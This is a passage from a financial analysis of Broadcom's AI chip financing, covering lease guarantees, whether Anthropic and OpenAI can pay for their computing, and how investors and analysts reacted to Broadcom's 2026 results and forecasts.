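Nvidia has an advantage with lenders because its GPUs are easier to resell than custom chips. Broadcom may therefore have to guarantee a larger share of each loan to get the same interest rate. A custom chip may cost half as much as a GPU, but some of that saving depends on Broadcom taking a risk it might otherwise charge for.

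Competition could also weaken Broadcom's terms. If Nvidia offers a lab easier financing, Broadcom will be under pressure to guarantee more or accept more notes. A lab short of cash might reasonably choose the chip with the better loan, even if another chip produces cheaper tokens.

### Can Anthropic pay?

Tan said that each gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion of annual revenue, which he called "a hell of a business model". Repaying $35 billion over five years at an assumed 7% interest takes $8.5 billion a year. Adding 22V Research's estimate of $2 billion for a building with power brings the annual total to about $10.5 billion. If Tan's figure is right, that would leave almost two-thirds of the revenue for research, staff and other costs.

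Anthropic doesn't seem to earn that much yet. Fortune reported that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $68 billion. Parekh put its 2026 capacity at 5 gigawatts, which would make its annual revenue about $14 billion per gigawatt, less than half of Tan's figure. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since not all of that capacity would have been running during the quarter.

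Part of the gap is unavoidable because a lab also uses its chips to train new models, which brings in no immediate revenue. Tan may have meant a gigawatt that serves customers full time. But a lab pays rent on all its chips, so revenue across its whole capacity is the better test.

Anthropic is close to breaking even before certain financial charges. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. Its net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half, according to 杨, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Rijo's coverage. The third-quarter net loss came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Such charges don't use cash and can grow when a company becomes more valuable, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic can pay its rent.

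Its commitments are a more serious concern. They totaled about $895 billion at the start of November, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though they stretch over many years and about a quarter are conditional. The Broadcom leases alone will cost $32 billion a year before interest once all the equipment is in use, which would have been 47% of annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing, but not as fast as Tan's figure implies. Parekh expects it to have over 15 gigawatts in 2028. The table shows how much revenue it would need by the last quarter of that year, at an annual rate, and how fast it would have to grow from the third quarter of 2026:

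| | Revenue per gigawatt | Annual revenue from 15 GW | Growth needed each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay for the computing alone | $10.5 billion | $158 billion | 10% |
| Tan's figure | $30 billion | $450 billion | 23% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, well above both rates but down from about 144% the quarter before. If growth keeps slowing that quickly, Anthropic will miss Tan's figure and could struggle even to pay for its computing. It also has other expenses, so 10% a quarter is a minimum.

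Selling new shares would help Anthropic pay its rent on the Broadcom leases. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, the sale would raise about $59 billion before fees. That would cover a little less than two years of rent at full deployment, but Anthropic has many other bills to pay with the money.

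### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because less of its financial information is public. At the same $10.5 billion per gigawatt a year, the 6.3 gigawatts Tan expects it to deploy in 2027 and 2028 would cost about $66 billion a year. Jalapeño systems may be cheaper than Anthropic's TPU racks. If the chips cost $25 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Tan's range, the yearly cost would be about $51 billion.

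OpenAI must also pay for $288 billion of cloud contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the Microsoft spending may overlap with the Jalapeño plan if Microsoft buys the chips and rents the capacity to OpenAI. In that case, Microsoft would take on some of the risk that Broadcom and its lenders would otherwise carry.

Financing will matter to OpenAI sooner than its small share of the 2027 plan suggests. Someone would have to buy the chips for a large early-2028 deployment before the end of 2027, when OpenAI will have had Jalapeño in service for only about a year. Lenders would have to judge the resale value of Jalapeño's successor before anyone had used it at scale, so Broadcom's guarantee could cover most of the loan.

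## How investors reacted

Broadcom's shares fell 2.7% on September 3, 2026, the day after the company reported record revenue and forecast that its AI business would double in each of the next two years. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.1% the same day, according to Veiga's *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (2026).

### How a share can fall on record results

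Investors pay for the profits they expect, so good news they already counted on doesn't raise the price. Suppose they see an even chance that a company will raise its forecast. They think its shares would be worth $500 with a higher forecast and $420 without one, so they pay about $460. If the company then reports record sales but doesn't raise its forecast, the shares fall almost 9%, to $420, even though the business is no worse than it was the day before.

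A company's own guidance is often the easiest benchmark to beat. Broadcom's third-quarter AI revenue, for example, was about 4% above its guidance. Analysts take that guidance into account, but the average of their published estimates, called the consensus, can be higher or lower. Some investors hope for a figure above both. Traders call this the "whisper number", which is unpublished and varies from one investor to another.

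Broadcom has probably raised those hopes by beating consensus so regularly that a small beat is no longer a surprise. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) reported nine quarters in a row in which the company's adjusted earnings per share exceeded the average estimate.

### Results and guidance against consensus

Consensus estimates differ because data companies poll different groups of analysts. Rooprai, reporting for Reuters, used estimates from LSEG and, for AI guidance, Visible Alpha. The table's other third-quarter revenue estimates come from, in order, Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, 24/7 Wall St. and INDmoney. The FactSet and margin figures also come from INDmoney.

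| | Broadcom | Reuters' consensus figure | Other consensus figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $29.59 billion | $29.36 billion | $29.43, $29.44 and $29.49 billion |
| Third-quarter adjusted earnings per share | $3.32 | $3.24 | $3.24 |
| Fourth-quarter revenue guidance | $34.8 billion | $35.03 billion | $34.68 billion (FactSet) |
| Fourth-quarter AI revenue guidance | $21.7 billion | $21.33 billion | – |
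| Fourth-quarter operating margin guidance | 66% | – | about 66.5% |

Third-quarter revenue beat consensus by 0.3% to 0.8%, and adjusted earnings beat it by 2.5%. Fourth-quarter revenue guidance missed LSEG's consensus by 0.7% but beat FactSet's by 0.3%.

News reports mostly blamed the fall in the shares on that revenue guidance, but the shortfall was in software and other chips, not AI chips. Broadcom forecast about $0.4 billion more AI revenue than analysts expected. Its guidance leaves $13.1 billion for everything else, while analysts' average forecasts imply about $13.7 billion. The comparison is rough because it combines two polls of analysts, but even FactSet's lower average for total revenue implies about $13.35 billion.

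The margin guidance was slightly more disappointing. A 66.5% margin on LSEG's revenue estimate would produce $23.3 billion in operating income. Broadcom's guidance implies $23.0 billion, 1.4% less.

### From the release to the next day's close

The shares changed direction several times in less than a day:

| Time (New York) | Price | Change from the September 2 close |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, close | $367.24 | – |
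| After the press release | – | about −3% |
| During the call | – | about +2% |
| September 2, 7:59 p.m. | $364.23 | −0.8% |
| September 3, just after the open | – | −5.9% |
| September 3, close | about $357 | −2.7% |

Broadcom's shares fell at first, but accounts of the drop differ. iTiger's *Broadcom's Stunning AI Chip Forecast Dwarfs Short-Term Revenue Miss* put it at over 6%. Far fewer shares trade in the evening than during the day, so prices can jump around, and news outlets quote them at different moments. INDmoney reported that the shares rose during the call when Tan gave the forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028, which weren't in the press release.

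Selling resumed the next morning. Broadcom's shares fell 5.9% in early trading, their largest drop since August 14, according to 每日经济新闻's *博通股价下跌5.9%，创8月14日以来最大跌幅* (2026). They recovered more than half of that loss by the close but still ended the day down about $10, which reduced the company's market value by roughly $47 billion.

Options traders had expected a larger move. Before the results, option prices implied that the shares would rise or fall by about 7% by the end of the week, INDmoney noted.

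Patrick Moorhead, who runs the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, thought the call had helped. In Reuters' *Broadcom raises AI chip forecast as Big Tech keeps writing bigger checks* (2026), he described the gigawatts planned for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "committed capacity, not aspiration". That goes too far, since much of the 2028 capacity is only "line of sight". He also said the plans closed "most of the gap to what the market wanted", which suggests some investors had hoped for more.

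### Why the fall in June was larger

Broadcom's shares fell about 14% on June 4, the day after its second-quarter results, according to Miller (2026) in *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO) Posts Record AI Revenue, Shares Fall*. AI revenue had risen 143% from a year earlier, but total revenue was slightly below analysts' estimates. Investors were more disappointed that Tan kept his forecast for fiscal 2027 at "over $100 billion".

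Harlan Sur of JPMorgan had asked Tan about a higher figure on the June call. In *As Shares Fall, Analyst Are Boosting their Broadcom Price Targets*, MarketBeat attributed the sell-off partly to Tan's answer. UBS was also disappointed that Broadcom hadn't raised its AI forecasts, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service.

Expectations were also higher in June. The shares reached a record close of $480.77 on June 2, according to SentiSense's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Soars, Yet Stock Slides After Q3 Beat* (2026). By September 2 they had fallen 24%, so investors had already lost some optimism before the third-quarter results came out.

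Deutsche Bank's estimates help explain why the new forecasts didn't lift the shares more. In June, the bank attributed Broadcom's unchanged outlook to "conservatism" and expected AI revenue of $125 billion in fiscal 2027 and $190 billion in fiscal 2028, according to interactive investor's *Why Broadcom crash could be buying opportunity*. Tan's September forecasts were $10 billion lower than the bank's for fiscal 2027 and $40 billion higher for fiscal 2028. An investor who shared the bank's view would have been a little disappointed by the fiscal 2027 forecast, and the better news was about fiscal 2028, which is much harder to predict.

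### From the Samsung news to December

On September 9, OpenAI said it was working with Samsung on its next chips. Broadcom's shares closed at $364.38 that day, down 13.7% from a month earlier, and Ehsan attributed part of that decline to uncertainty about Samsung's role.

The timing doesn't support that explanation. A 13.7% decline implies a price of about $422 a month earlier. The shares had already fallen to $367 by September 2, before either the results or the Samsung news, which accounts for about 95% of the month's decline. They closed about $7 higher on September 9 than on September 3. Samsung is also a Broadcom partner. In July, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding worth over $200 billion, which Rooprai described as a way for Broadcom to rely less on any single manufacturer.

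Competition for Google's business may also explain part of the August decline. That month, the chip designer Marvell made a custom chip deal with Google that could give Google a stake in Marvell worth up to $12.2 billion. Reuters cited the deal and concerns about AI spending as reasons Broadcom's shares had gained only about 6% in 2026, well behind other chip stocks.

Broadcom's shares ended September at $351.19, according to Google Finance. They rose 4.2% on October 27, the day after the announcement of the $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, according to a Fortune figure cited in AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026). Investors seem to have cared more about the money for Anthropic's orders than about the guarantee Broadcom gave to secure that money. But other AI stocks also rose that day, so the financing may not account for the whole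 gain.

The gain didn't last. The shares rose 2.3% on November 30 to close at $327.08, but that was still 11% below their price just before the September results and 32% below the June record. They had also lost all of their gain for the year.

Goldman Sachs had by then cut its price target, the price it expects the shares to reach within 12 months, from $540 to $460. UBS had cut its target from $470 to $425. Both still recommended buying the shares, EconoTimes reported.

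Investors may want more than the guided $21.7 billion of AI revenue when Broadcom reports on December 9. If Broadcom beat its guidance by 4%, as it did in the third quarter, it would report about $22.6 billion. A result between those two figures would exceed guidance but could still disappoint some investors.

### What analysts concluded

Most analysts have recommended the shares throughout. At the end of September, Google Finance listed 27 Buy, three Hold and no Sell ratings. The average price target was $519, 48% above the share price, but targets ranged from $350 to $630.

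The table shows some of the individual ratings and targets. "Overweight" is roughly a buy recommendation, and "Neutral" a hold. The June figures come from *Broadcom Boasts Record Q2, But It Wasn't Good Enough For Wall Street* (2026) and Newsquawk, and the later ones from Google Finance and EconoTimes.

| Firm and analyst | Rating | Target before June results | Target after June results | Later target |
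|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, Harlan Sur | Overweight | $500 | $580 | – |
| KeyBanc, John Vinh | Overweight | $500 | $575 | – |
| Benchmark, Cody Acree | Buy | $485 | $545 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | $485 | $502 | – |
| Citi | Buy | $500 | $500 | – |
| UBS | Buy | $490 | $485 | $425 (November) |
| DA Davidson, Gil Luria | Neutral | $375 | $400 | – |
| Bernstein, Stacy Rasgon | – | – | – | $575 (September) |
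| Goldman Sachs | Buy | – | – | $460 (November) |

Optimists mainly argue that Broadcom's forecasts are too cautious. Morgan Stanley said in June that it expected the company's outlook to "remain conservative", and Citi advised clients to buy after the sell-off because it could better foresee Broadcom's AI sales for 2028. Sur raised his price target by 16% just after Tan declined to give him a higher forecast.

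Rasgon, the analyst who challenged Tan over revenue per gigawatt, still set a high price target, so he evidently doesn't think that problem makes the shares a bad investment.

Luria stayed neutral, and Macquarie downgraded the shares in June. INDmoney, an Indian investment platform, was positive overall but worried about Broadcom's reliance on a few large customers. The company's five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. INDmoney also listed Google's other suppliers and Broadcom's lease guarantees as risks, and worried that flat software sales would do less to protect margins as AI chips became a larger share of revenue.

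The October financing, which Citi and Morgan Stanley helped arrange, has since increased the guarantees. Banks are supposed to keep their research separate from their deal-making, but both of these banks now have a business interest in Broadcom's financing plans while also publishing opinions on its shares.

### What the share price can show about the forecasts

The fall on September 3 is reasonable evidence that the news was, overall, slightly worse than investors had expected. Google Finance gives Broadcom a beta of 1.24, which means its shares have tended to move about 1.24 times as much as the market. The S&P 500 gained 1.1% that day, so Broadcom's shares would normally have risen about 1.4%. They did about four percentage points worse.

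This doesn't show that investors rejected the forecast for fiscal 2028. If they had previously expected $190 billion, as Deutsche Bank did, and now fully believed Tan's $230 billion, the additional $40 billion would add about $4 to that year's earnings per share at a 60% margin. The September 2 share price was about 12 times Tan's earnings target of $30 a share. At that multiple, the extra $4 would be worth nearly $50 a share.

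The shares fell by $10 despite the new forecast. Investors may have doubted the forecast or already expected something close to it. Worries about margins, competition or what happens after 2028 could also have outweighed it. The price reflects all of these views, so it can't show which mattered most.

Interest rates also affect the stock price. The yield on 10-year US government bonds was 4.77% on September 3, up from as low as 4.20% at the start of the year, Veiga reported. When investors can earn more on safe bonds, they pay less for profits that are years away, even if they expect those profits to be just as large.

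The lower price at the end of November is no easier to interpret. An investor who bought at $327 and wanted to earn 12% a year would need the shares to reach about $406 by the end of fiscal 2028, ignoring dividends. That price would be 13.5 times earnings if Broadcom earned Tan's figure of $30 a share, or about 20 times if it earned only $20. An investor who believed Tan but expected AI spending to peak in 2028 could therefore pay the same price as one who expected a third less profit that year and steady growth afterward.
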